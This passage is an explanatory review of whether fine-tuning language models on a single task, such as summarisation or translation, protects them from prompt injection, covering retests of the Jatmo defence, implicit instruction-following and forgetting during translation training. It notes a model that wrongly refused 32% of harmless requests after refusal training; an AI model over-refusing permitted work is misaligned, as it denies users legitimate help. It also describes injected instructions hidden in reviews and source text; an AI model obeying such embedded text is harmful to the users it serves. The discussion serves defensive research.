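| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The base models resisted attacks much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but about 14, 36 and 16 of the 144 attacks still succeeded on them. The smallest and largest of the three models differed by only two successful attacks.

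These rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.5% from 2023, because the two studies counted different things. The retest counted a response as hijacked if the extra word came at the end, even after a good summary, whereas the 2023 rule would have counted that response as safe. The newer rule may also overcount, because a model that copied the last few words of its input could be counted as hijacked without following any instruction. The date test accepted anything that looked like a date, so it would also have counted a base model that ran on past its summary and invented another dated review.

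Suri and McCrae describe some of the failures but don't say how common each was. The models sometimes followed plain imperatives, and occasionally followed instructions in other languages or a mixture of languages. Words associated with programming could make a model write irrelevant code instead of a summary. This last failure looks more like a base model continuing a familiar kind of text than like obedience, but a customer would find it just as unwelcome. The language result may not apply to translation models, because foreign text was unusual input for models trained on English reviews but would be normal input for a model trained to translate from Chinese.

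### What the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 result adds

The 2023 experiment compared a prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo with a fine-tuned davinci-002. The two models differed in instruction tuning, training on the task, and whether they received a prompt. Piet and colleagues attributed the result to starting from a base model. They expected fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model to give no protection, "since the model would already know how to interpret a multitude of tasks", but they did not test this.

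The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo in the retest is close to the missing experiment. It was trained on the same single task as the base models, using the same pairs, and all 144 attacks still worked. If single-task training were enough to make a model ignore other instructions, at least some attacks should have failed. The result supports the Jatmo expectation and suggests that developers may not be able to narrow a chat model just by training it on its task.

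However, this result comes from one model in an unusual case. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, so training GPT-3.5-Turbo on them required little change in its behavior. When a model already assigns a high probability to the desired output, the loss is small and training tends to change the weights little. Fine-tuning the same model on human translations, or for much longer, might alter it more. The attacks were also easy for a capable model to follow, since it could add a word to a summary and still write the summary. An instruction that conflicted with the task, such as one to answer a question instead of translating it, might have revealed a partial loss of instruction-following.

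The comparison also mixes the effect of instruction tuning with the effects of model size and family. Meta and Alibaba both released chat versions of the base models in the retest, so fine-tuning Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on the same training pairs and attacking both in the same way would have isolated the effect of instruction tuning far better.

### Quality against safety

Suri and McCrae argue that better models are easier to hijack. In their table, the order of the models by summary quality matches their order by attack success. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5-Turbo differs from the others in instruction tuning, which is enough to explain its position. Without it, only three models from two families remain, and the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

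The measure of quality is doubtful as well. ROUGE-L scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference summary, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. GPT-3.5 wrote the references, so the metric favors summaries written like GPT-3.5's, which mostly explains GPT-3.5-Turbo's score of 0.88. A good summary in different words would score lower. Among the base models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen has both the highest score and the highest attack rate. But the only closely related model tested is much smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of size or of each model family's training data.

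Evidence from other studies is mixed. The Jatmo models came within 2% of their teacher's quality while resisting nearly every attack, and in the WMT 2024 test suite better translators were slightly harder to divert. But among the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models that Farajidizaji and Raina tested, larger ones were generally better at following contrary instructions. General ability may well trade off against safety, because a model has to be able to carry out an injected request before it can obey one. But translation is a much narrower ability, and the retest doesn't show that improving it makes a translator less safe.

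### Other retests, and whether developers can still use the method

No one besides Suri and McCrae seems to have independently retested Jatmo, and they did not test translation. Researchers have paid more attention to StruQ and its successor SecAlign, which protect general models. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested both on a wider range of tasks and injected instructions, and found them less effective than their developers had reported. That result does not apply directly to single-task models, but Jatmo's original tests were similarly narrow, with one injected goal repeated across seven tasks.

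The original experiment can no longer be rerun as published, because OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning of davinci-002 in October 2024. It scheduled the model's shutdown for 28 September 2026 and that of customers' existing fine-tuned versions for 23 October. For new fine-tuning, OpenAI recommended GPT-4o mini, an instruction-tuned model. Piet and colleagues had warned against this substitution and urged companies to keep base models available for fine-tuning. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning altogether. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027.

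Developers can still fine-tune base models whose weights are public, either on their own machines or through a hosted service. Seven of the 22 models in Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup*, the list for its fine-tuning service Tinker, are base models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.1. But the company recommends base models only for research or for developers who run all the later training themselves. For a model that is good at one specific task, it advises starting from one that has already had that training. This is sensible advice for someone who wants quality from a small dataset, but a developer who follows it will start with the instruction-following that Jatmo was designed to avoid.

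## How single-task training can produce instruction-following

A developer who starts from a base model avoids instruction tuning, but the finished model may still follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on one narrow task, such as writing poems or solving school mathematics problems, and most of the resulting models also answered unrelated requests. They use the term "implicit instruction tuning" for training that produces instruction-following without being meant to. Their finding contradicts the first premise of the Jatmo argument, that language models follow instructions only after instruction tuning.

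### Training on answers without questions

In a blog post also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt recalls that the work began when he removed the instructions from a training set. He expected to confirm that a model trained this way would not follow instructions, but it followed them reasonably well.

Hewitt and colleagues call the method response tuning. It uses the same loss as instruction tuning, but with an empty string in place of the instruction:

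−log p(response | empty string)

The model still receives the tags that mark the user's and assistant's turns, but the user's turn is empty. Training can therefore teach it what good responses look like in general, but not which response belongs to which instruction.

The researchers trained all the weights of two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on only the responses from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen instructions and responses. A judge then compared each model's replies to the AlpacaEval requests with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The response-tuned Llama 2 won 43.3% of the comparisons, and the untouched base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

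The researchers checked two simple explanations. The tags contained the words "user" and "assistant", which might suggest a helpful reply, but when the researchers replaced these words with the letters A and B, Llama 2's win rate was still 41.8%. Some LIMA responses also begin by restating the question, which would reveal the missing instruction. After the researchers used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such responses, OLMo's win rate barely changed, at 43.3%.

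Another possibility is that pretraining has already taught the model which responses suit which instructions. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions with their responses and checked how often

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is a good answer to a different, randomly chosen instruction. They call this the response-ranking capability. A model that had no preference would satisfy the inequality half the time. Base Llama 2 satisfied it 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. OLMo scored 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after.

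A model can rank responses correctly and still not answer requests. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model gives a probability of 0.2 to a request for another recipe, 0.001 to the tiramisu recipe and 0.00001 to an essay about volcanoes. (Real probabilities for texts of this length are far smaller.) The recipe is more likely than the essay, but the model will most likely write another request. Response tuning makes answers of all kinds more likely than further requests, and the recipe remains more likely than the essay because the base model already ranked it higher.

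The ranking test is fairly easy, though. A tiramisu recipe shares many words with a request for one, so a model that merely kept to the topic would often pass. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) provides somewhat better evidence, from response tuning done independently on newer models. An, Kim and Kim added refusals of harmful requests to the training responses, but not the requests themselves. A refusal shares fewer words with a request than an answer does, so a model that refuses the right requests must have connected the two in some other way. With 500 refusals added to 1,000 ordinary responses, Gemma 2 9B refused 88% of harmful test requests, compared with 42% without them. Mistral 7B improved much less, from 21% to 49%. Gemma also became more cautious in general, and wrongly refused 32% of harmless requests worded like harmful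 ones, up from 17%.

### Five narrow tasks

Response tuning still exposes the model to a broad range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next removed this breadth by fine-tuning on one task at a time, this time with the inputs included. They used:

- 374 short requests for Python code, with the code;
- 1,000 school mathematics problems, with worked solutions;
- 571 poems, each following a request to write a poem with that title;
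- 1,000 recipes, each following the name of the dish;
- 1,000 chess games in standard notation, each following the two players' ratings.

One might expect a model trained only on poems to answer everything with a poem, or to fail on other requests. The table gives win rates against the LIMA-tuned version of the same model.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
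| Python | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for the poetry-tuned Llama 2, but its results list that figure for mathematics.) The researchers' rule of thumb is that a base model's output has a win rate in the low single digits, while reasonable responses win more than 10% of the time. Training on four of the five tasks puts both models above 10%, though Python only barely does so for OLMo.

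Every model except the chess one gave some kind of answer in English when asked how the US states got their names. The recipe model's answer began with a hyphen, like all the recipes it was trained on, but then listed states instead of ingredients. The answers were not very good, and one attributed Kentucky's name to a Colonel James Kent.

The chess model replied with a chess game, as it did to nearly everything. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. If almost every training output starts with "1. e4", the model can reduce its loss by making that opening likely whatever the input. This can't be the whole explanation, because the recipes all began with the same character too, a hyphen. The difference may be that a hyphen can introduce a list of anything, whereas little besides more chess makes sense after "1. e4 e5". The chess inputs also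 contained only ratings, with no request in ordinary language.

The chess example shows that training on one task can make a model do that task on almost any input. Translation is very different, because the form of the output doesn't keep the model on its task. Translations begin in as many ways as their sources do, and an output that starts in French can continue as a translation, an answer or a poem.

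The other models' outputs had the style of the training task mainly when the request resembled the training data. For the mathematics model, Hewitt and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to compare each LIMA instruction's similarity to the training problems with the reply's similarity to the training solutions. Requests very similar to the training problems produced solutions in the training format. Most other requests produced ordinary replies, except that they ended like every solution in the dataset, with a line containing four hash signs and a whole number. So the fine-tuning changed replies to unrelated requests, but only in a detail unrelated to whether the model answered them.

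Hewitt and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model adapted to one task as thoroughly as they would test a general chatbot. This is sensible for a translation product, even though none of their five tasks was translation.

### Three rules instead of training

Why would such different kinds of training have the same effect? Hewitt and colleagues suggest that very simple changes are enough to turn a base model into one that follows instructions, so many kinds of training make them by accident. As evidence, they wrote such a change by hand. For each possible next token w after the text x, they multiplied the base model's probability by one from a small set of rules:

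p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary, which makes the results add up to 1. The rules give each token a score, and a score of s multiplies the token's probability by e^s relative to a token with a score of zero. There are three rules:

- Ending: the score of the token that ends the response rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens.
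- Fixed changes: fifteen tokens get the same score at every step. Characters used in the formatting tags get −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while new lines, list markers and the exclamation mark get +1.
- Repetition: any token that has already appeared gets −1.5.

For example, suppose the base model gives 60% to the bracket that opens a formatting tag, 10% to "Sure", and 30% to other tokens that the rules don't affect. The bracket's score of −4 multiplies its share by about 0.018, reducing it to 1.1%. The three shares now add up to 41.1%, and dividing by this total gives the bracket 2.7% and "Sure" 24%. The model is now much more likely to start a reply than to print another tag.

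With all three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, about the same as after fine-tuning on mathematics. It won 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 16.3% without the fixed changes. The ending rule matters most because base models tend to keep writing long after a good answer would have ended. Hewitt added the repetition penalty because he noticed that base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it. The published code also applies this penalty to the words of the instruction, although the paper describes it as covering only the response. The wider penalty may help more, since base models often repeat the prompt.

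The three rules contain no information about recipes, kickball or the names of states, and they never depend on what the instruction means. The base model must therefore supply the connection between a question about kickball and an explanation of kickball. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this alone does not make the remaining changes simple. A weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and working out which moves to change could still be very hard. The three rules show that the changes can be simple for moderately good answers.

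They don't show that fine-tuning makes these particular changes. In his post, Hewitt answers "Probably not" to the question of whether models learn the rules during single-task fine-tuning. He also chose the rules and their scores by trying them on a separate set of requests, so they reflect much human knowledge about what is wrong with a base model's replies. A random small change to a base model would be unlikely to have the same effect.

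The result suggests that a base model is a poor example of a model without instruction-following. It already has most of what it needs to follow instructions, but other continuations are more likely. This also complicates the relearning test, which compares the narrowed model with a base model fine-tuned on the same translations. If that baseline already answers some requests, a narrowed model that relearns no faster may still have kept much of its ability to follow instructions.

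### How strong the evidence is

The win rates are measured against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on LIMA's roughly one thousand examples, which is a weak assistant by current standards. A model that wins 23% of these comparisons has not necessarily answered 23% of requests well. The true share could be higher, because a model can lose with an acceptable answer, or lower, if it often won with a poor answer because the opponent's was worse.

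An and colleagues address this for response tuning by having three students judge each reply on its own, across 805 requests. The table shows the share of replies the students found acceptable, with LIMA as the training data.

| Base model | Untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 87% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 92% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 96% | 96% |
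| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 83% | 86% |

On two other training sets, between 81% and 97% of the response-tuned models' replies were acceptable. Including the instructions in training still helped with detail. On a benchmark that splits each request into separate requirements, the Llama model met 36% of the requirements before tuning, 69% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning.

These ratings make it hard to attribute response tuning's results to weak comparisons, but they don't cover single-task fine-tuning. The closest case in the study is a Llama model that An and colleagues trained on 1,000 passages from news articles. GPT-4 rated its replies to general requests 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 after response tuning on LIMA. However, the researchers had first used GPT-4o to rewrite the passages in the tone of a friendly assistant, so the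 training text was no longer ordinary news.

Having a chat model rewrite the training text may affect whether a model learns to follow instructions. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, cut 80,000 web texts in two and had a chat model write a new second half for each. They then trained base models to produce the new second half from the first. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10, Mistral 7B rose from 3.73 to 7.29 when trained on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations, but fell slightly, to 3.57, when trained on the original web text. Llama 2 7B improved less, from 3.88 to 5.12. The training text contained no instructions, so something about the way a chat model writes seems to have been enough to teach instruction-following.

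Single-task training can produce instruction-following even when the training text doesn't come from a chat model. The poems and recipes that Hewitt and colleagues used came from people, but most of their training inputs were requests or questions. "Write a poem called" followed by a title is an instruction, so training a model on 571 examples of it is a narrow form of instruction tuning. Training on the original web text, which had neither requests nor a chat model's style, had no effect. A translation model's training data might have either. If every input includes an instruction to translate, the model is being trained to carry out one instruction. Using a chat model's translations means training on its writing, though a translation leaves much less freedom of style than a continuation does.

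An older study suggests that instruction tuning teaches less than it appears to. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a small T5 model on hundreds of tasks after stripping the task descriptions of their meaning. For classification tasks they kept only the list of allowed labels, and for most others they removed the description altogether. The resulting models did nearly as well as models trained with full descriptions. With one training example per task, accuracy on new classification tasks rose from about 13% to 43%, but guessing at random among the allowed labels scored 42.6%. Much of the apparent gain from instruction tuning therefore came from learning what an answer should look like. This supports the idea that the step from base model to instruction follower is small. It also means that a benchmark score can rise because the output is better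 formatted, even if the model is no better at following the request. This objection applies less to the open-ended replies that An and colleagues collected, because a well-formatted reply on the wrong subject would not be acceptable.

Some of the gap between 2.4% and 23% may also come from the fine-tuned models having learned to handle the chat format. Changing the tags to letters ruled out the meaning of the words "user" and "assistant" as an explanation, but every model in the main comparisons still received its requests between tags. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write something after the second tag, whereas an untuned model may never have seen the tags and often prints more of them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an extreme case: the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when prompts used the chat format, so the researchers had to give it plain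 text.

If so, the base models were better at answering than their scores suggest. An and colleagues found that they could bring out this ability without any training. They gave untuned models a short description of a helpful assistant and four sample replies, without the requests those replies answered. GPT-4 rated the models' answers about as highly as when the prompt included the requests. When the prompt had only a heading for the question and another for the answer, the models' answers were relevant but much worse.

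### Base models that have already seen instructions

These results would not be surprising if the base models' pretraining data had included examples of instruction-following. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, because Meta has not published its training data. They included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately added instruction data, and the results were similar. An and colleagues also tested an OLMo model. After response tuning, it won 37% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version. The effect therefore does not require deliberately added instruction data.

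Ordinary web text contains many requests and answers. Suri and McCrae suggest that their Jatmo-style models sometimes followed commands because the pretraining data included programming forums, how-to guides and tutorials. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Removing such pages would require pretraining a new model, which would probably be worse at translating questions and instructions.

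Developers of newer base models often deliberately add instruction data during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that a growing number of mainstream models do this. The amounts can be small. *OctoThinker* (2025) used mixtures with 1% instruction data and found that the models then learned better from reinforcement learning (training by reward), with the benefit appearing after 150 to 200 steps of it.

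*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on OLMo's successor, describes the model's mid-training data in unusual detail. Of the 100 billion tokens in the mixture, 1.1 billion were instruction-tuning examples, 5 billion came from Flan, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, and about 14 billion were synthetic questions and answers. The instruction-tuning examples alone made up about 1.45 million documents, over a thousand times as many as LIMA contains. The developers still call the result a base model. They have good reason to add such data, because in a comparison at an earlier stage of development, the model averaged 50.7 on base-model benchmarks with instruction data and worked reasoning in the mixture and 48.8 without them. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

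The developers left out the special markers that separate turns in a chat. When they included them, the model kept printing the markers in its answers, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 49% to zero, mostly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With the same template written in ordinary characters, the model scored 46%. A base model can therefore have trained on more than a million instructions without having seen the chat format, so gibberish in response to a chat prompt is not evidence that it had no instruction data.

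Base models also differ a great deal in how readily they answer questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that, without a template, Qwen2.5 base models answered every test question, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The researchers call DeepSeek-V3-Base "a nearly pure base model". The Jatmo argument's second premise, that a base model fine-tuned on one task has had no instruction tuning, is therefore doubtful for many models released since 2024. A developer using the method would need to know what went into mid-training, which few companies disclose in this detail.

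Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the single-task experiments on these newer models. I expect the effect to be stronger, since these models were trained directly to follow instructions, but heavier training on instructions in one format may make the ability depend more on that format.

### Why the Jatmo models resisted attack

Jatmo's single-task models, by contrast, followed fewer than 0.5% of injected instructions, but the two studies tested different inputs. Hewitt and colleagues gave their models free-standing requests that looked nothing like the training task. In Jatmo, Piet and colleagues put a short instruction into a long text that looked just like the training data, so almost everything in the input pointed to the trained task.

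The mathematics model kept to its training format on inputs that resembled its training data and answered normally elsewhere. A Jatmo model could likewise translate any passage that looks like a novel, including a command in the middle of it, but answer a bare question about US states. Nobody has reported giving the Jatmo models free-standing requests, so their low rates of successful injection are weak evidence about whether they could follow instructions. Suri and McCrae found higher rates, between about 10% and 25%, which is compatible with this account because their attacks were more varied and some contained text quite unlike product reviews.

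Other differences between the studies could each explain part of the gap. The Jatmo models never received an instruction in training, whereas most of the models that Hewitt and colleagues tested did. The base models were also different. Scoring was much stricter in the Jatmo study, where only the exact injected word counted, while an AlpacaEval judge can prefer any reply that is somewhat better than the alternative.

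People translate every kind of text, so a translation model has no clear boundary between inputs that belong to its task and inputs that don't. "How did US states get their names?" is unlike a recipe title, but it is a normal sentence to translate. If the similarity account is right, a model trained on a wide range of texts, including many questions and commands, should translate nearly everything a user types, because nearly all of it will resemble the training data. But a question typed by itself may be unfamiliar enough to a model trained only on novels that the model answers it.

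A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would start with two versions of one base model, identical except that only one had instruction data in mid-training. The Olmo 3 developers trained a pair much like this for their benchmark comparison, though one version also lacked the worked reasoning. Researchers would fine-tune each version to translate, once on novels alone and once on varied text with many questions and commands. They would then repeat both runs with an instruction to translate before every input. Finally, they would give every model the same few hundred requests in three settings: as a chat message, alone as source text, and inside a longer passage. They would record whether the model translated each request, answered it or did something else.

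If similarity to the training data explains the Jatmo results, the same model should answer many requests in chat form but few inside a passage, and training on varied text should reduce its answers to requests that are the entire source text. If Jatmo-style training leaves a model unable to follow instructions, the models trained without an instruction to translate should answer hardly any requests in any setting. If instruction data in mid-training is mainly responsible, the version trained without that data should answer far fewer requests than the version trained with it, even in chat form.

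## What translation fine-tuning takes from an instruction-tuned model

A developer can also start from an instruction-tuned model and train it only on translations, hoping that it will lose its other abilities. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo's obedience to all 144 injected instructions suggests that this won't work, but that model had trained on only 1,500 summaries. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) measured a wide range of abilities in instruction-tuned models before and after training on about a million sentence pairs. The larger model kept much of its general ability but almost stopped responding to requests about how to translate, such as a request for formal address. This is nearly the opposite of what a company would want from a narrow translator.

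### Why new training damages old abilities

At each training step, the software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on the current examples, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. When the examples are all translations, this calculation doesn't include the effect on arithmetic, even if arithmetic depends on the same weights. The model can therefore lose earlier abilities that the new training data doesn't exercise, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

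Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that a network forgets when it learns one task and then another, but not when examples of both tasks alternate throughout training, because each change to the weights then has to suit both. They also argue that forgetting may be avoidable because a large network can perform a task equally well with many different weight settings. A good solution to the new task therefore probably lies close to the settings that worked for the old one, but ordinary training does little to steer the weights toward it.

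Forgetting is also uneven. An ability suffers most if it depends on weights that fine-tuning changes a lot, and may survive if those weights barely change.

### A million sentence pairs

In their main experiment, Scholz and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on a million translation examples, half from English and half into English. They trained one version on Spanish and another on Arabic. Every example used the same instruction to translate a sentence into the target language and write nothing else, and they computed the loss only on the translation.

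COMET measures translation quality with a neural network trained to imitate human ratings. The COMET score for Spanish rose slightly, from 86.0 to 87.0, while the average over eight general benchmarks fell from 66.8 to 55.8. That average hides large differences between the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After Spanish | After Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 78.7 | 53.0 | 56.9 |
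| DROP (questions about a passage) | 61.5 | 36.4 | 48.7 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 64.5 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 55.0 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.2 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 85.3 | 82.1 | 85.2 |
| HumanEval+ (the same, with stricter tests) | 79.8 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.8 | 25.9 | 25.0 |

IFEval is the most direct measure of instruction-following, and its score fell further than any other benchmark's after Spanish translation training. The 8-billion-parameter model ended at 53.0, close to the 54.3 of the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B Instruct without translation training. So it followed general instructions poorly, but it still followed some of them. It also wrote Python functions almost as well as before, after a million training examples unrelated to programming.

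The fall on DROP is harder to interpret. Adding just 800 general examples to the million translations returned the score to about 62. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model to read, so it had probably lost the expected answer format rather than the underlying skill. Oddly, adding about 900,000 brought the score back only to 45.7. Excluding IFEval and DROP, the average loss after Spanish training was 6.3 points.

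The researchers first trained the 1-billion-parameter model to translate into English from Amharic, Arabic or Spanish. Its general average fell by 6.3, 8.1 and 7.0 points respectively. COMET rose by 25.9 points for Amharic, which the model could barely translate before, but by only 4.9 for Spanish, so the gain in translation did not predict the general loss. The 8-billion-parameter model lost more general ability and gained less in translation, but its training data also came from a different source and covered different translation directions, so the comparison can't show that larger models forget more.

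### Formality, gender and length

General benchmarks do not cover translation controls. *IFMTBench* (2026), a test of many such controls, separates requirements that a program can mark as met or unmet, such as glossary terms and an intact file structure, from matters of degree, such as tone and consistency with background information. Scholz and colleagues tested three controls:

- Formality: the model translates each English sentence once with a request for formal language and once with a request for informal language. The score is the share of translations with the requested form, leaving out those that the scoring program can't classify. A model that ignored the requests would score about 50%.
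- Grammatical gender: the request is for the opposite of the gender that the source suggests. A translation passes if it contains none of the words that mark the wrong gender, so a model that ignored the request would still pass occasionally.
- Length: the model has to write a translation shorter or longer than the source. The score is the share of outputs that are shorter or longer than the same model's translation without the request.

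The table shows the results for the model trained on Spanish.

| Control | Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | English to Spanish | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Formality | English to German | 94.0% | 58.8% |
| Gender | English to Spanish | 51.5% | 17.8% |
| Gender | English to German | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| Shorter | Spanish and English | 80.4% | 21.4% |
| Longer | Spanish and English | 70.2% | 24.5% |

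These falls are more severe than they look, because a model that ignored the instruction would still score above zero on each measure. Formality ended just above the 50% expected from such a model. On Spanish gender, nearly every other training method tested also scored between 16% and 20%, which suggests that a model scores roughly this much without following the instruction. Translations had almost the same average length whether the request was for a shorter text, a longer one or neither.

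The German results are the most revealing, because the training data contained no German. The model translated German almost as well as before (87.4 on COMET, down from 87.6) and presumably still had the vocabulary for formal and informal German, but it had mostly stopped choosing between them on request. Training on Spanish had apparently taught it to ignore any extra request in a translation prompt, in any language.

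A developer who monitored only COMET would see a small improvement and none of this damage. In one of the paper's examples, the original model was asked to translate a question about someone's favourite film into formal Spanish and did so, but after training it used the informal "tu". This mistake can make a business letter sound rude, and subtitles that ignore a length limit may not fit on the screen.

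### A penalty that protects general ability

Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to reduce forgetting. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that matter to the old abilities:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ_i* is its value before the new training, and L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task. F_i estimates how much the old abilities depend on weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare each term to a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

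If λ is 1,000 and a weight with an F of 0.2 moves by 0.1, the penalty is 500 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 1. For a weight with an F of 0.002, the same move adds a penalty of only 0.01. The values in a real model are usually much smaller. Training can then learn the new task mainly by moving weights with a low F. When the 2016 researchers used the same stiffness for every weight, the network retained the old task but could not learn the new one properly.

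F comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each weight. The software runs the model on a data sample representing the old abilities, calculates how changing each weight would affect the probability of the correct output, and averages the squares of these effects. The developer therefore chooses what to protect by choosing the sample.

Scholz and colleagues compared EWC with ten other methods and found that it preserved general ability best. Their results tables include two EWC runs for Spanish. The run reported in the abstract estimated F from 10,000 general examples and lost 1.7 points, ending with a general average of 65.1. The run used as an example on the first page, with 800 general examples and 1,600 examples of translation controls, lost 3.5 points and ended at 63.3. (Its individual benchmark scores average 63.1, so the 63.3 may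 be a small error.) The 1.7-point loss is the right figure for EWC at its best, but the larger loss in the other run shows that the result depends on the sample.

The next table compares the main methods after training on Spanish. "Controls" is the researchers' average score for formality, gender and length. A model that ignored every request would probably score about 30.

| Method | COMET | General average | IFEval | Controls |
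|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0 | 66.8 | 78.7 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| EWC, general sample | 87.0 | 65.1 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC, general and control sample | 87.0 | 63.3 | 69.7 | 35.0 |
| Mixing in about 900,000 general examples | 86.9 | 60.0 | 60.3 | 34.5 |
| Mixing in 800 general and 1,600 control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 55.1 | 67.0 |
| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 | 69.1 | 53.3 |
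| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 33.2 |

With the general sample, EWC recovered about three quarters of the loss on IFEval without reducing translation quality. But formality control was 55.5%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, and gender control was 18.2%. Requests for a longer translation had a little more effect, but COMET fell to 74.3 on those outputs, so much of the added text was probably not good translation.

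Two results count against the explanation that the general sample failed to identify the weights behind the controls. When the researchers estimated F from control examples alone, the controls scored only 34.8, and general ability fell to 58.1. The estimates from the different samples also put most of the importance in the same layers, although their estimates for individual weights within those layers could still differ.

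Scholz and colleagues suggest instead that the two kinds of ability relate differently to the training data. EWC reached the same COMET score as ordinary fine-tuning while holding general ability nearly constant, so learning to translate cannot require large changes to the weights behind the general benchmarks. The controls, however, operate on translation inputs. Each of the million examples updates the weights that produce translations, and EWC's fixed penalty may be too weak to counter those updates. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers call it a hypothesis and did not measure how far individual weights moved.

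The same reasoning explains why several other methods had little effect. Some of them penalise the new model when its output differs from the old model's, but they compare the two only on translation examples, where the output has to change. They leave the model's answers to other requests unconstrained. Selective projection decay did better on the controls. It pulls a group of weights back towards their old values only when the current update seems to be in the wrong direction. The researchers could not confirm that this was why it did better.

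### Mixing in other examples

Data mixing adds examples of the old abilities to the new training data, so that both kinds influence every stage of training. The method is simple, but the added examples have to be chosen well. Adding about 900,000 general instructions and responses raised the IFEval score from 53.0 to 60.3 but barely improved the controls. Training took about 54 hours on four processors, compared with 17 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same hardware.

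A much smaller addition of 1,600 examples of formality and gender requests, about 0.16% of the data, raised formality control to 95.1% and gender control to 78.4%, both well above the original model's scores. Length control, which the added examples did not cover, remained as poor as before. Examples for one control did not restore the other either. A model trained with gender examples but no formality examples scored 53.7% on formality.

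Even the successes came from tests that worded the added requests the same way as the training data. When Scholz and colleagues trained on formality requests worded differently from those in the test, formality control was only 53.8%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The model had learned to respond to one phrase but had not relearned what a request for formality means. Customers word their requests in many ways, so a translation company would need to train on far more varied wording. The researchers tried only one alternative wording for each control, so it remains unknown whether several hundred would produce a more general skill.

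### Why the unwanted ability outlasts the wanted one

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the Spanish model's general average by about a sixth and its IFEval score by about a third, and it removed nearly all of the model's control over formality, gender and length. A company that used this model would have a translator that can still write Python but ignores "use formal address". The training did not target coding ability, but it did, in effect, train the model to ignore instructions like this one.

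A prompt that requests a formal translation looks almost exactly like the training prompts, with a few words added. In a million examples, the correct output depended only on the source sentence and the target language, so training favored ignoring anything else in such a prompt. A programming exercise looks quite different from the training prompts. The mathematics model that Hewitt and colleagues trained showed a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

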